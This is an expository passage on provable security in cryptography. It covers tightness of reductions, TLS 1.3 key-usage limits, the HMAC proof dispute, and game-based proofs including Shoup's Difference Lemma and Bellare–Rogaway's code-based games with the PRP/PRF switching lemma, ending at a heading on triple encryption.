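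The theorem holds only if all messages have the same length. If an adversary may mix lengths, it can forge a tag after two queries. It requests the tag t of a one-block message b, and then the tag t′ of the one-block message t. The two-block message b followed by a zero block has the tag E_K(t XOR 0), which is t′. Putting the message's length in the first block fixes this. Appending the length as a final block does not, and Bellare and colleagues break that version with three queries.

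### Tightness and RSA full-domain hash

CBC-MAC's bound loses by adding a term. Other reductions lose by a factor, and the standard way to measure the loss is the one in Menezes (2012), in *Another Look at Provable Security*, a talk at Eurocrypt. If an adversary takes time T and succeeds with probability ε, and the reduction turns it into a solver that takes time T′ and succeeds with probability ε′, then the tightness gap is

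(T′ · ε) / (T · ε′).

A reduction is tight if the gap is close to 1. The ElGamal reduction has a gap of about 2, because the solver is as fast as the adversary and has half the advantage. In the random-oracle variant, the solver has to pick one of t hash queries, so the gap is t.

RSA full-domain hash (RSA-FDH) is the usual example of a large gap. The signer has a public modulus N, a public exponent e and a private exponent d. To sign a message M, the signer hashes it to a number H(M) between 0 and N − 1 and publishes S = H(M)ᵈ mod N. Anyone can check that Sᵉ mod N equals H(M). The hardness assumption is that, given a random number y, nobody can find x with xᵉ mod N = y.

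Bellare and Rogaway's proof treats H as a random oracle, so the reduction chooses the hash values. It guesses which hash query the forger will use for its forgery and answers that one with y. For every other message it picks a random x and gives xᵉ as the hash, so it can return x as the signature without knowing d. If the guess is right, the forged signature is the solution for y. The guess is right with probability 1/q_h, where q_h is the number of hash queries, so the gap between the forger's success probability and the reduction's is a factor of q_h.

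In 2000 Jean-Sébastien Coron published a better proof, in which the reduction puts y in many answers. For a small random share p of the messages, it gives y · xᵉ as the hash. A forged signature on any of these, divided by x, solves the problem, but the reduction can't sign them. It succeeds if none of the q_s messages the forger wants signed is in this share and the forged one is. The probability of this is (1 − p)^(q_s) · p, which is highest at p ≈ 1/q_s, and the gap is then about 2.7 · q_s.

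Coron's gap is smaller because an attacker can compute as many hashes as its own machines allow but has to get each signature from the signer. Bellare and colleagues separated running time from queries in their bound for the same reason, since a system can often limit an attacker's queries but not its computing.

Menezes assumes that a 1,024-bit modulus protects against attacks of up to 2⁸⁰ steps and that the forger makes 2⁶⁰ hash queries. The table gives his figures and the same calculation for Coron's proof, with a billion (2³⁰) signatures per key.

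| Reduction | Gap | Guarantee with a 1,024-bit modulus | Modulus needed for a guarantee of 2⁸⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tight one | 1 | 2⁸⁰ steps | 1,024 bits |
| Coron | about 2³¹ | about 2⁴⁹ steps | about 2,048 bits |
| Bellare and Rogaway | 2⁶⁰ | 2²⁰ steps | about 4,000 bits |

An ordinary computer performs 2²⁰ steps almost instantly, so with a 1,024-bit modulus the older proof guarantees nothing of practical value. RSA signing time grows roughly with the cube of the modulus length, so doubling the length makes signing about eight times slower, and going to 4,000 bits makes it about sixty times slower. Menezes remarks that nobody would take a recommendation of 4,000 bits seriously, although by 2012 Coron's proof was twelve years old and required a much shorter modulus.

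Bellare and Rogaway designed a variant of RSA-FDH called PSS, which adds fresh random bits to each signature and has a nearly tight proof. Coron argued in 2002 that any reduction for RSA-FDH itself must lose a factor of about q_s. Ten years later Saqib Kakvi and Eike Kiltz found a gap in his argument and gave a tight proof, but from a stronger assumption about RSA.

### Record limits in TLS 1.3

Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the protocol that encrypts web traffic, and its designers used a concrete bound to decide how much data one key may protect. TLS splits data into records of at most 2¹⁴ bytes and often encrypts them with AES-GCM, which applies AES to successive counter values, XORs the outputs with the message, and adds a tag.

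Because AES is a permutation, its outputs for different counter values never repeat, whereas a truly random stream of blocks would repeat sooner or later. An adversary can therefore learn a little from the absence of repeats. For example, if two ciphertext blocks under one key are equal, the plaintext blocks must be different. The confidentiality bound in Günther (2026), in *Usage Limits on AEAD Algorithms*, a draft from the internet's standards community, is

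advantage ≤ (s + q + 1)²/2¹²⁹,

where q is now the number of records and s the total number of blocks in them. This is roughly the number of pairs of blocks divided by 2¹²⁸. It assumes that AES behaves like a random permutation.

The target in TLS is a confidentiality advantage below 2⁻⁶⁰, so (s + q + 1)² must stay below 2⁶⁹, and s + q + 1 below 2^34.5. A full-size record adds 2¹⁰ to s and 1 to q, so dividing by 2¹⁰ + 1 gives a limit of about 2^24.5 records, or 24 million. The *Limits on Key Usage* section of the 2018 TLS 1.3 standard gives the same number. A server that sends a gigabyte per second over one connection reaches this limit, about 390 gigabytes, in six and a half minutes.

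*Limits on Authenticated Encryption Use in TLS* (Luykx and Paterson, 2016), a note that applies bounds from published proofs to TLS, contains the analysis behind the number. The working group was then discussing whether TLS 1.3 needed a way to change keys during a connection. The 2018 standard includes one and recommends using it before the limit is reached. A draft of the revised standard made this a requirement. The revision, *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026), replaced the 2018 text in July 2026.

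The target of 2⁻⁶⁰ is a matter of judgement. GCM's designers once illustrated their own bound with an advantage of 2⁻¹⁸, which would allow about two million times as many records. The bound also leaves out attacks on AES itself. Günther notes that an attacker who can compute AES 2⁸⁰ times offline finds a 128-bit key with probability 2⁻⁴⁸, which is far above 2⁻⁶⁰ however few records the key protects. Günther considers this attack impractical for now because it would cost a great deal of money for a chance of less than one in 281 trillion.

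Other schemes have very different limits. ChaCha20-Poly1305, the main alternative in TLS, has no confidentiality term of this kind, because its underlying function may repeat outputs. One version of CCM, another AES scheme, has tags of only 64 bits, so an application that aims for a forgery probability of at most 2⁻⁵⁰ with messages of up to 2 KB has to stop after 2¹³ failed forgeries, compared with 2⁶⁴ for AES-GCM.

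### Proofs quoted without their loss

Koblitz and Menezes object that cryptographers often prove a non-tight theorem and then describe the scheme as just "provably secure". Menezes gives the example of identity-based encryption, in which a user's name or address serves as the public key. In 2008 Xavier Boyen compared three such schemes. The gaps in their reductions grow at least in proportion to the number of random oracle queries, its square and its cube, respectively. Boyen recommended the first scheme, partly for its "fairly efficient security reduction", called the second safe to use, and advised against the third. He later co-authored an internet standard for the first two that does not recommend larger parameters to make up for the gaps.

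Menezes lists replies that a defender of a scheme with a non-tight proof might give. Someone may find a tighter proof later, a small change to the scheme may allow one, or the scheme may be secure even though no tight proof exists. The first two happened with RSA-FDH. His list ends with what he calls the nightmare scenario, in which the scheme is insecure and nobody has noticed, and he gives an example of that too.

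Suppose n users each have their own MAC key, and the adversary wins by forging a tag for any one of them. The standard proof picks a user at random, gives that user the key under attack, and generates all the other keys itself. The adversary attacks the chosen user with probability 1/n, so the gap is n. Eli Biham's attack shows that this gap can be real. The adversary gets every user to tag the same message, then tries keys until one produces one of those n tags. With 80-bit keys, 80-bit tags and 2²⁰ users, the adversary finds one user's key after about 2⁶⁰ attempts instead of 2⁸⁰. According to Menezes, several published protocols whose proofs contain this step are open to similar attacks.

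The theorem was correct, and its formula included the factor n, so only people who quoted the result without that factor were misled. But they could not have determined from the gap alone whether an attack existed. Menezes describes a repair in which each pair of users includes a unique public string in everything they tag. The repair blocks Biham's attack, although its proof has exactly the same gap. A large gap is a reason to look for an attack or a better proof, but failing to find either leaves open whether an attack exists.

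Practice has partly caught up. Günther's draft treats attacks on many keys separately and forbids using single-key limits where a protocol has many keys, as TLS does once it changes keys. But software lags behind. One participant in the TLS discussions complained that OpenSSL, a widely used library, leaves each application to keep to the limit.

### The HMAC dispute

HMAC turns a hash function into a MAC by hashing the message together with the key and then hashing the result with the key again. In 2006 Bellare proved it secure on the assumption that the hash function's compression function, which processes one block at a time, behaves like a random function to anyone without the key. He estimated that the bound justified HMAC's close relative NMAC for up to roughly 2^(c/2)/m queries, where c is the length in bits of the hash function's internal state and m is the maximum message length in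 blocks. The estimate assumes that the best attack on the compression function is to try every key.

On 19 February 2012 Koblitz and Menezes posted a paper that claimed a "fundamental flaw" in this proof. *The HMAC brawl* (Bernstein 2012) collected the reactions. Bellare objected strongly to the word "flaw". Yehuda Lindell wrote that there was no error, and that the critics seemed unfamiliar with the "non-uniform model" Bellare had used. Jonathan Katz shared other researchers' concern that Menezes was to give an invited talk at Eurocrypt, the talk that contains the examples above. On 17 March a new version of the paper replaced "flaw" with "defect from a practice-oriented standpoint".

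Bernstein traces the trouble to how Bellare and colleagues defined a cipher's insecurity in 1994, as the greatest advantage of any adversary within given limits on time and queries. This includes algorithms that nobody knows how to find. An algorithm might contain a constant that would take 2¹⁰⁰ steps to compute, but the definition counts only the time the algorithm takes once it has the constant. Complexity theorists call such adversaries non-uniform.

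AES shows how much this matters. If AES behaves at all randomly, the number of keys for which the encryption of the all-zero block starts with a 1 will differ from half of the 2¹²⁸ possible keys by something like 2⁶⁴, just as a long series of coin tosses rarely comes out exactly even. So either "output this bit" or "output the opposite bit" is an adversary with an advantage of around 2⁻⁶⁴, after a single query and almost no time. Nobody knows which of the two it is, but the definition only requires that one exists. In 2005 Bellare and Rogaway suggested that one might conjecture that the insecurity of AES was about t/2¹²⁸ + q/2¹²⁸, with t measured in AES computations. That conjecture is almost certainly false under their own definition, because it gives only about 2⁻¹²⁷ for such an adversary.

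Bellare's HMAC reduction was non-uniform because it contained a pair of messages that must exist but nobody could be expected to find. His theorem therefore holds only if the compression function's insecurity is measured against non-uniform algorithms too, some of which do better than trying every key. The theorem multiplies this insecurity by about the square of the number of queries. If we ignore message length and take c = 128, an insecurity of 2⁻¹²⁸ allows about 2⁶⁴ queries, while an insecurity of 2⁻⁶⁴ allows only about 2³².

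Lindell was therefore right that the theorem had no error, and Koblitz and Menezes were right that the numerical estimate did not follow from it. The CBC-MAC theorem mostly avoids this problem because its reduction is an explicit procedure. Anyone who has a forger can run the reduction to get an attack on AES, so what matters is how well people can attack AES. In 2014 Peter Gaži, Krzysztof Pietrzak and Michal Rybár gave a proof for NMAC that also uses an explicit reduction.

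### Tight proofs for post-quantum signatures

Tightness is again under discussion because many signature schemes intended to withstand quantum computers use the Fiat–Shamir method, whose usual proof is far from tight. The reduction runs the forger, then reruns it from one particular hash query with a different answer. If both runs produce a forgery based on that query, the two signatures reveal the solution to the hard problem. Because both runs must succeed, a forger that makes q_h hash queries and succeeds with probability ε yields a solver that succeeds with probability only about ε²/q_h. For example, a forger that makes 2⁶⁰ queries and succeeds once in a thousand attempts yields a solver that succeeds about once in 2⁸⁰.

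Many of these schemes depend on the learning with errors (LWE) problem. A solver receives a random matrix A and a vector b = As + e, where s is secret and e is a vector of small random errors. It must find s in the search version, but in the decision version it only has to tell b from a random vector, much as a DDH solver only has to recognise gᵘᵛ. The search version is at least as hard, so it is the safer assumption. Reductions between the two versions exist, but they lose so much that a tight proof from decision LWE gives little concrete assurance based on the hardness of search LWE.

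According to the German information security research centre CISPA (2026), a Crypto 2026 paper by Nico Döttling and Stefano Tessaro presents the first efficient lattice signature with a tight reduction from search LWE and no trapdoor in the scheme. An earlier approach, from 2008, has a simple tight reduction from a search problem, but the signer needs a trapdoor, and the code that uses it tends to be complex and fragile. Fiat–Shamir schemes need no trapdoor, but their tight proofs relied on decision problems such as decision LWE. In the new scheme, only the reduction uses a trapdoor, so users don't have to implement one.

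Whether designers adopt such a scheme will depend on its size and speed. It competes with simpler signatures that have non-tight proofs. Their designers can enlarge the parameters to cover the loss or, as with RSA-FDH, ignore the loss and choose parameters based on the best known attacks.

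## Proof by a sequence of games

The CBC-MAC proof makes two changes to the forgery game and adds up their effects. Cryptographers later turned this method into a general proof format. The author starts with the game that defines security and changes it a little at a time until the adversary can win only by luck.

### The hybrid argument

Goldwasser and Micali searched for a one-bit change in the message that shifts the adversary's behaviour. They called this search a "sampling walk" and pictured it as moving along the edges of an l-dimensional cube whose corners are the l-bit messages. Later writers called it the hybrid argument, because each intermediate object combines parts of the two objects being compared. Goldreich credits the technique to their paper in *Preface to Shafi & Silvio's book* (2019), while Arora calls it "Yao's hybrid argument" in the *COS522* lecture notes (2011).

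Andrew Yao's version concerns pseudorandom generators, algorithms that stretch a short random seed into a longer string of m bits that should look random. A generator passes the next-bit test if nobody can feasibly predict any bit of its output from the bits before it with a probability noticeably above ½. Yao proved in 1982 that a generator that passes this test passes every feasible test of randomness.

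Suppose some algorithm D can tell the generator's output from a random string, outputting 1 more often on the generator's output by a margin ε. Let hybrid i be a string whose first i bits come from the generator and whose other bits are random. Hybrid 0 is completely random and hybrid m is the generator's whole output. If pᵢ is the probability that D outputs 1 on hybrid i, then

ε = p_m − p₀ = (p₁ − p₀) + (p₂ − p₁) + … + (p_m − p_(m−1)),

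so at least one of the m differences is ε/m or more. Hybrids i − 1 and i differ only in bit i, which is random in one and comes from the generator in the other. To predict bit i from the earlier ones, a predictor fills position i with a random guess, fills the remaining positions with random bits, and runs D. If D outputs 1, the predictor keeps its guess, and otherwise it reverses it. It is right with probability ½ + (pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁), which is at least ½ + ε/m.

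Stanford's notes *Pseudo-Random Number Generators* state the theorem with this factor of m. For a generator with a million bits of output, a distinguisher with an advantage of one in a million yields a predictor that beats chance by only about one in a trillion. The theorem was influential long before a proof was widely available. Reyzin writes in *Notes for BU CAS CS 538* that, as far as he understands, Yao found the proof after his paper appeared and never published it.

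### Schemes with several primitives

Every step of Yao's argument makes the same kind of change for the same reason. This doesn't work when a scheme combines different primitives, such as a cipher that hides the message and a MAC that protects it from tampering. A reduction receives a challenge for one primitive and has to run the rest of the scheme itself. If the challenge is for the MAC and the adversary succeeds by exploiting the cipher, that success doesn't help the reduction break the MAC.

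A direct proof therefore needs a reduction for each way the adversary might win and an argument that these cover every case. The cases also depend on one another. To show that the ciphertexts reveal nothing, the author needs to know that the adversary hasn't forged one and had it decrypted, but the adversary's chance of forging one might depend on what it has learned from the ciphertexts. In *Sequences of Games* (2004), a tutorial from which many cryptographers still learn the method, Victor Shoup warns that such proofs can become "so messy, complicated, and subtle as to be nearly impossible to verify".

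Shoup cites a 1989 paper by Bellare and Goldwasser as an early proof clearly organised as a sequence of games, and a 1996 paper by Kilian and Rogaway as the start of a more formal style. He had also organised his own proofs as sequences of games for several years, including in the 2001 paper that exposed a gap in the accepted proof for OAEP, a padding method for RSA encryption.

### Shoup's three kinds of step

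Game 0 is the game from the security definition, with one fixed adversary. Let Wᵢ be the event that the adversary wins Game i. The author bounds the difference between Pr[Wᵢ] and Pr[Wᵢ₊₁] for each pair of neighbouring games, and directly calculates the probability of winning the last one. Shoup found from experience that three kinds of step between games are enough.

A step based on indistinguishability replaces one object with another that the adversary supposedly cannot distinguish from it, such as a pseudorandom string with a random one. The author justifies the step with a reduction that receives one of the two objects, unlabeled, and uses it to run the game with the adversary. The adversary is playing Game i if the reduction received the first object and Game i + 1 if it received the second. The reduction outputs 1 when the adversary wins, so its advantage equals the difference between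 Pr[Wᵢ] and Pr[Wᵢ₊₁].

The ElGamal proof has one such step. Game 1 replaces Xʳ with a random group element, and the solver S from that proof is the reduction. Shoup also treats the hashed variant, whose ciphertext is (gʳ, H(Xʳ) XOR M). His proof replaces Xʳ with a random group element, which DDH justifies, and then replaces the hash of that element with a random string. The second replacement requires the assumption that the hash of a random group element is hard to tell from a random string. Each assumption contributes one term, and neither reduction involves the other assumption. The proof needs no random oracle, and Shoup notes that suitable hash functions exist without unproved assumptions, although they may be less practical.

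In a step based on a failure event, the two games run identically unless some unlikely event happens. The author can then use what Shoup calls the Difference Lemma. Let W and W′ be events, and let Fail be a third event such that, whenever Fail does not happen, W happens exactly when W′ does. Then

|Pr[W] − Pr[W′]| ≤ Pr[Fail].

To prove it, split each probability according to whether Fail happens:

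Pr[W] = Pr[W and Fail] + Pr[W and not Fail],
Pr[W′] = Pr[W′ and Fail] + Pr[W′ and not Fail].

The last terms on the two lines are equal by assumption, so they cancel when we subtract, leaving Pr[W and Fail] − Pr[W′ and Fail]. Both probabilities lie between 0 and Pr[Fail], so they differ by at most Pr[Fail].

Shoup calls the lemma "completely trivial" but thinks it deserves a name because proofs use it so often. It requires all three events to belong to the same random experiment, so he advises authors to imagine both games running with the same coin tosses. In *Code-Based Game-Playing Proofs and the Security of Triple Encryption* (2006), Bellare and Rogaway instead write games as programs and mark the failure with a variable called a flag. The first version of their paper appeared at almost the same time as Shoup's tutorial, and Shoup considers the choice between the two styles mainly a matter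 of taste. When Pr[Fail] is inconvenient to bound in either game, the author can follow the event through later games and bound it there, which is one way to avoid circular arguments like the one about the cipher and the MAC.

The third kind, a bridging step, describes the same game differently, only to make the next step easier to follow. The probability of winning doesn't change.

### A complete proof

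Let F be a function that takes a key K and an n-bit input and returns an ℓ-bit output. F is pseudorandom if no feasible algorithm D can tell F_K, for a random key K, from a function f drawn uniformly from all functions with the same input and output lengths. D can only query the function. D's advantage, Adv_F(D), is the difference between the probabilities that it outputs 1 in the two cases.

To encrypt an ℓ-bit message m, the sender picks a random n-bit string r and sends

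(r, F_K(r) XOR m).

The receiver knows K, so it can compute F_K(r) and XOR it with the second part to recover m.

**Game 0.** This is the version of the IND-CPA game in which every query is a pair of messages.

1. The challenger picks a random key K and a random bit b.
2. The adversary A makes q queries. In query i it submits two ℓ-bit messages, and the challenger picks a random rᵢ and returns (rᵢ, F_K(rᵢ) XOR m), where m is the left message if b = 0 and the right one if b = 1.
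3. A outputs b′ and wins if b′ = b.

**Game 1.** The challenger uses a random function f instead of F_K. This is an indistinguishability step. The reduction D has access to an oracle that is either F_K or f. It picks b itself, runs A, and answers each query by picking a random rᵢ, asking its oracle for the value at rᵢ, and XORing this value with the left or right message. It outputs 1 if A wins. With F_K as the oracle, A is playing Game 0, and with f it is playing Game 1, so

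|Pr[W₀] − Pr[W₁]| = Adv_F(D).

D makes q oracle queries and takes only slightly longer than A.

Before the next change, a bridging step describes f in another way. Shoup imagines a gnome in a box who answers queries to f, giving a fresh random string for each new input and looking up the earlier answer in a table for each repeated one. In Game 1, the gnome can draw the random strings P₁ to P_q before the game starts. It then uses Pᵢ as the mask for query i, unless rᵢ has come up before, in which case it reuses the earlier mask. The masks have exactly the same distribution as the outputs of a random function, so Pr[W₁] does not change.

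**Game 2.** The gnome becomes forgetful and always uses Pᵢ, even when rᵢ repeats. The result would be useless for communication, since a receiver could not decrypt two messages that share an r but have different masks, but no one has to use Game 2. It only has to be close to Game 1. With the same coin tosses, the two games are identical unless two of the values r₁ to r_q are equal. There are q(q − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair is equal with probability 1/2ⁿ, so by the Difference Lemma

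|Pr[W₁] − Pr[W₂]| ≤ q(q − 1)/2ⁿ⁺¹.

In Game 2 the challenger hides each message with its own random mask, which it uses nowhere else. This is the one-time pad, so the distribution of what A sees does not depend on b, and Pr[W₂] = ½ whatever A does.

Adding the steps gives

Pr[W₀] ≤ ½ + Adv_F(D) + q(q − 1)/2ⁿ⁺¹.

The advantage of A is 2 · Pr[W₀] − 1, so

Adv(A) ≤ 2 · Adv_F(D) + q(q − 1)/2ⁿ.

For q = 2³² messages (about four billion) and n = 128, the second term is almost exactly 2⁶⁴/2¹²⁸ = 2⁻⁶⁴, or about one in 18 quintillion. With n = 64 it is almost 1, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for that many messages.

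The second term reflects a real attack. The adversary submits the all-zero message on the left every time and a different message on the right each time. If two values of r coincide, their masks are the same, so the two masked messages are equal if b = 0 and different if b = 1. Otherwise, the adversary guesses. Its advantage is the probability of a repeat, which is about q(q − 1)/2ⁿ⁺¹ when that probability is small, or half the second term. The factor of 2 comes from the Difference Lemma, which allows for an adversary that always wins one game and always loses the other when Fail happens. But in Game 2 the adversary wins half the time even when Fail happens, so a more careful calculation would halve the term.

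Using AES for F requires one more game. The author first replaces AES with a random permutation, which adds 2 · Adv_prp to the bound, and then replaces the permutation with a random function, as in the CBC-MAC proof. The second replacement adds at most q²/2ⁿ, about another 2⁻⁶⁴ for four billion messages, so apart from the AES term, the bound is about 2⁻⁶³. The rest of the proof is unchanged.

### Adding a second primitive

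The scheme is IND-CPA secure but not IND-CCA secure. In the IND-CCA game, the adversary can flip one bit in the second part of the challenge ciphertext, request the decryption, and receive the original message with that bit flipped. The proof is still correct, because Game 0 did not allow decryption queries and a sequence of games can only establish the security that its first game defines.

Shoup repairs the scheme by adding a tag. The sender computes c = F_K(r) XOR m and sends (r, c, t), where t is a MAC on r and c under a second, independent key. The receiver rejects any ciphertext whose tag is wrong. The proof adds a game immediately after Game 0, in which the challenger answers every decryption query with "reject". The adversary can detect this change only if it submits a new ciphertext with a valid tag.

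Suppose it submits (r, c, t) and the challenger has already sent a ciphertext with the same r and c. The tags must then be different, because the rules forbid submitting a ciphertext that the challenger produced. Each pair (r, c) has only one valid tag, so t is wrong and "reject" is the correct answer. If r and c have not appeared together before, a valid t is a forgery. A reduction B can turn this into an attack on the MAC by guessing which of the q′ decryption queries contains the first forgery and submitting that one. It guesses correctly with probability 1/q′. In terms of the adversary's advantage, the steps are:

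| Change to the game | Why the adversary rarely notices | Largest effect on the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Answer every decryption query with "reject" | It would have to forge a tag | 2q′ · Adv_mac(B) |
| Replace F_K with a random function | F is pseudorandom | 2 · Adv_F(D) |
| Give every ciphertext a fresh mask | Two values of r would have to coincide | q(q − 1)/2ⁿ |

The adversary's advantage in the last game is 0, so its advantage in the IND-CCA game is at most the sum of the right-hand column. The reduction for F never has to decrypt, because by then the game no longer includes decryption. Only the loss in the MAC term grows with the number of decryption queries, so a designer who wants to reduce it can look for a better MAC or a tighter reduction to it.

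### What a referee can check

A referee can check each row of such a table separately. Suppose a designer saves space by using the same key K for both the cipher and the MAC. The row that replaces F_K is then no longer justified, because the reduction D can query F_K but does not know K, so it can't compute the tags the adversary expects. The scheme might still be secure, but the referee can name the step that needs a new argument. To find this problem, the referee only has to check whether the game uses K anywhere except through F_K.

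The format also shows how a design change affects the proof. If the sender replaces the random r with a counter that never repeats, Games 1 and 2 are identical and the term q(q − 1)/2ⁿ disappears. A predictable r does no harm here because the message never enters F, whereas a counter made CBC encryption insecure because the adversary could cancel it out before the message reached the cipher.

### What the format leaves open

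Authors still skip steps. Mohnblatt observes that they will typically write "this can be shown using a simple reduction", or that if some event happens "we have found a collision in the hash function". The second remark combines a failure-event step with a reduction to finding collisions, and neither is written out. Such omissions save space and are usually harmless. In *A Framework for Game-Based Security Proofs*, Nowak (2007) found that cryptographers also rely on theorems they never state, and he had to state them before a computer could check the proofs.

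An example from Shoup's tutorial shows what an omitted step can conceal. To make F accept longer inputs, a designer can first shorten them with a keyed hash function. For any two distinct inputs fixed in advance, the hashes coincide with probability at most δ over the choice of hash key. The failure event is a coincidence among the hashes of the q inputs that the adversary chooses. Shoup bounds its probability by δ · q(q − 1)/2 in the game after the hop, where the outputs are random strings unrelated to the hash key, so he can treat the inputs as fixed before the key is chosen. The same argument fails in the game before the hop, because the adversary chooses each input after seeing earlier outputs that depend on the key. A referee who accepts the formula without asking which game it refers to has missed the reason it holds.

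Some proofs need more than game hops. The usual proof for Fiat–Shamir signatures, for example, reruns the forger from one of its hash queries, a technique called rewinding. A game hop compares the probabilities of an event in single runs of two games, and the errors from successive hops add up. Rewinding depends on two runs with a shared beginning, and its success probability of about ε²/q_h is not an error term that can be added to that sum. Authors can still use hops to simplify the game before rewinding, but they need a separate lemma for the rewinding.

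Shoup himself says that the technique is "certainly not applicable to all security proofs" and that it only organises a proof, whose ideas must come from elsewhere. He calls the choice and order of the games "a bit of a 'black art'". His example is Michael Luby and Charles Rackoff's construction of a pseudorandom permutation from pseudorandom functions. After the proof replaces two of these functions with random ones, two gnomes keep the tables for them. Shoup makes both gnomes forgetful at once instead of taking the more obvious route of one at a time, because with only one forgetful gnome the game is too complicated for an easy bound on the failure probability.

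A small step can also take a lot of work to prove. In a protocol such as TLS, the reduction for a single hop has to simulate everything the hop does not change, including message formats and session states. Brzuska, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, in *State Separation for Code-Based Game-Playing Proofs*, describe such reductions as conceptually simple but complicated by the details of real standards and implementations. To avoid mistakes in these reductions, they divide each game into separate pieces of code that call one another.

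## Games written as code

Shoup's Difference Lemma requires two games to run identically unless some event happens, and the author has to argue that they do. Bellare and Rogaway write both games as programs in *The Security of Triple Encryption and a Framework for Code-Based Game-Playing Proofs*, the Eurocrypt 2006 version of their manuscript, so a reader can check this condition by comparing the two programs.

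### Procedures and flags

In their framework, a game is a collection of procedures. Initialize runs first and may give the adversary an input, such as a public key. The adversary, also a program, then calls the game's oracles, which are procedures that return answers. When the adversary stops, Finalize takes its output and computes the game's output. The adversary sees only what the procedures return, not the game's variables. The only source of randomness is a statement that picks a uniformly random element of a finite set.

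The program below describes two games that answer queries to a function Fn on n-bit strings. Game P contains every line, and Game F leaves out the marked line.

```
procedure Initialize:
    T ← empty table

procedure Fn(x):
    if T[x] is undefined:
        y ← random n-bit string
        if y is already an output in T:
            bad ← true
            y ← random n-bit string not yet in T     (Game P only)
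        T[x] ← y
    return T[x]
```

Game F implements a random function, because every new input gets a fresh random string. Game P implements a random permutation, because it replaces any repeated string with a random unused one. Suppose that u of the N = 2ⁿ strings are already in the table. Game P can assign a given unused string either by picking it at the first attempt, with probability 1/N, or by picking a used string and then replacing it with the given one, with probability (u/N) · 1/(N − u). The sum is 1/(N − u), the probability under a uniform choice among the unused strings.

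The variable bad is a flag that starts as false and stays true once set. It marks the place where the games start to differ and has no effect on the answers. Two games are identical-until-bad if their code is the same except for statements that follow the setting of bad to true. Games P and F are identical-until-bad.

### The Fundamental Lemma

Let G and H be identical-until-bad, and let A be any adversary. The Fundamental Lemma of game-playing is

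|Pr[A outputs 1 in G] − Pr[A outputs 1 in H]| ≤ Pr[A sets bad in G].

To prove it, we draw random numbers before the run starts, as many as the game and the adversary could need. Each comes from a range whose size is a multiple of the size of every set that the programs sample from. A program then makes the i-th random choice by dividing the i-th number by the size of the set and using the remainder, which is uniform. Once the numbers are fixed, the run is deterministic.

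When G and H run on the same list, they execute the same statements on the same values until one of them sets bad, and the other sets it at the same moment. So each list makes both games set bad or neither. A's output can differ between the games only on lists that make them set bad, and the share of such lists is Pr[A sets bad in G].

The proof also shows that bad is set with the same probability in both games. Bellare and Rogaway call this principle "after bad is set, nothing matters". An author bounding this probability can delete or replace any code that runs after the flag is set, and usually picks whatever makes the calculation easiest. The one condition is that both games halt, which *Programming Language Techniques for Cryptographic Proofs* (Barthe, Grégoire and Zanella-Béguelin, 2010) states explicitly. If the new code could loop forever, some runs would never reach the end, where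 the flag is read.

Bellare and Rogaway describe Shoup's lemma as doing the same job with conditional probabilities instead of programs. In the code version, a reader can tell from the text of the programs that the games agree until bad is set, and Barthe and colleagues had a computer check this. But whoever writes the proof has to make the texts match. The obvious program for a random permutation picks directly from the unused strings, so it has no place for a flag. Someone has to rewrite it as Game P and show that the rewriting changed nothing, as the calculation with u and N does. If the program sets bad more often than it needs to, the bound is weaker but still true.

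Bellare and Rogaway trace the code-based method to Kilian and Rogaway's 1996 analysis of DESX, a variant of DES that mixes extra key bits into each block before and after encryption. Rogaway went on to use the method in many papers. Bellare and Rogaway first released their manuscript on 30 November 2004, under the title "The Game-Playing Technique".

### The switching lemma

Games P and F are the ones in the best-known application of the lemma. Block ciphers are permutations, but proofs are easier with random functions, whose outputs are independent of one another. The CBC-MAC proof and the encryption proof with AES both replaced a random permutation with a random function. The PRP/PRF switching lemma gives the cost of doing so. Let p be the probability that an adversary outputs 1 when its oracle is a random permutation on n-bit strings, and r the probability when it is a random function.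 If the adversary makes at most q queries, then

|p − r| ≤ q(q − 1)/2ⁿ⁺¹.

Barthe and colleagues attribute the standard proof to Impagliazzo and Rudich, and report that Bellare and Rogaway found a subtle error in it and gave a counterexample. The argument looks convincing. Suppose the oracle is a random function, let c be the probability that two different queries get the same answer, and let w be the probability that the adversary outputs 1 given that this happens. A random function whose answers are all different behaves exactly like a random permutation. So, given that there is no repeat, the adversary outputs 1 with probability p. Then

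r = (1 − c) · p + c · w,

and therefore |p − r| = c · |p − w| ≤ c. The bound follows from the same count of pairs as in the encryption proof.

The mistake is in the claim that, given no repeat, the adversary outputs 1 with probability p. Take n = 1, so that the oracle maps single bits to single bits. The adversary asks for the value at 0. If the answer is 0, it outputs 1 and stops. If the answer is 1, it asks for the value at 1, ignores what it gets, and outputs 0. With a random permutation it outputs 1 half the time, so p = ½. A random function has four equally likely pairs of values:

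| Value at 0 | Value at 1 | Queries made | Repeated answer? | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | no | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | no | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | no | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | yes | 0 |

Three of the four cases have no repeat, and the adversary outputs 1 in two of them, so given no repeat it outputs 1 with probability ⅔, not ½. An adversary that stops early has fewer chances to see a repeat, so runs in which it stops early are over-represented among the runs without one. The usual proof of the lemma is therefore wrong, although the lemma is true. The argument is valid for adversaries that always make exactly q different queries, and any adversary can pad its queries to do so. Shoup's proof assumes adversaries of this kind, although Barthe and colleagues think the restriction is unnecessary and makes the proof harder to understand.

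The proof with code never conditions on anything. Games P and F are identical-until-bad, so |p − r| is at most the probability that the adversary sets bad. Since nothing matters after bad is set, we can calculate this probability in Game F, where each new answer is a uniformly random string, whatever came before. When the game answers the i-th new input, the table holds at most i − 1 strings, so the program sets bad at that point with probability at most (i − 1)/2ⁿ. Adding these up for i = 1 to q gives

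(0 + 1 + … + (q − 1))/2ⁿ = q(q − 1)/2ⁿ⁺¹.

An adversary that stops early leaves out some of the terms. The AES-GCM confidentiality bound behind the TLS record limit has the same form, with the number of cipher calls in place of q.

Barthe and colleagues still object that Bellare and Rogaway left the bound on the probability that bad is set informal. Adding up the terms requires knowing that each bound holds for an adversary that chooses its queries based on earlier answers, and Barthe and colleagues developed a separate lemma for that step. Proofs without games can also avoid the error. Bellare and Rogaway included one in an appendix, and Chang and Nandi (2008) gave another, which they describe as simple and mathematically clear, in *A Short Proof of the PRP/PRF Switching Lemma*.

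### Triple encryption

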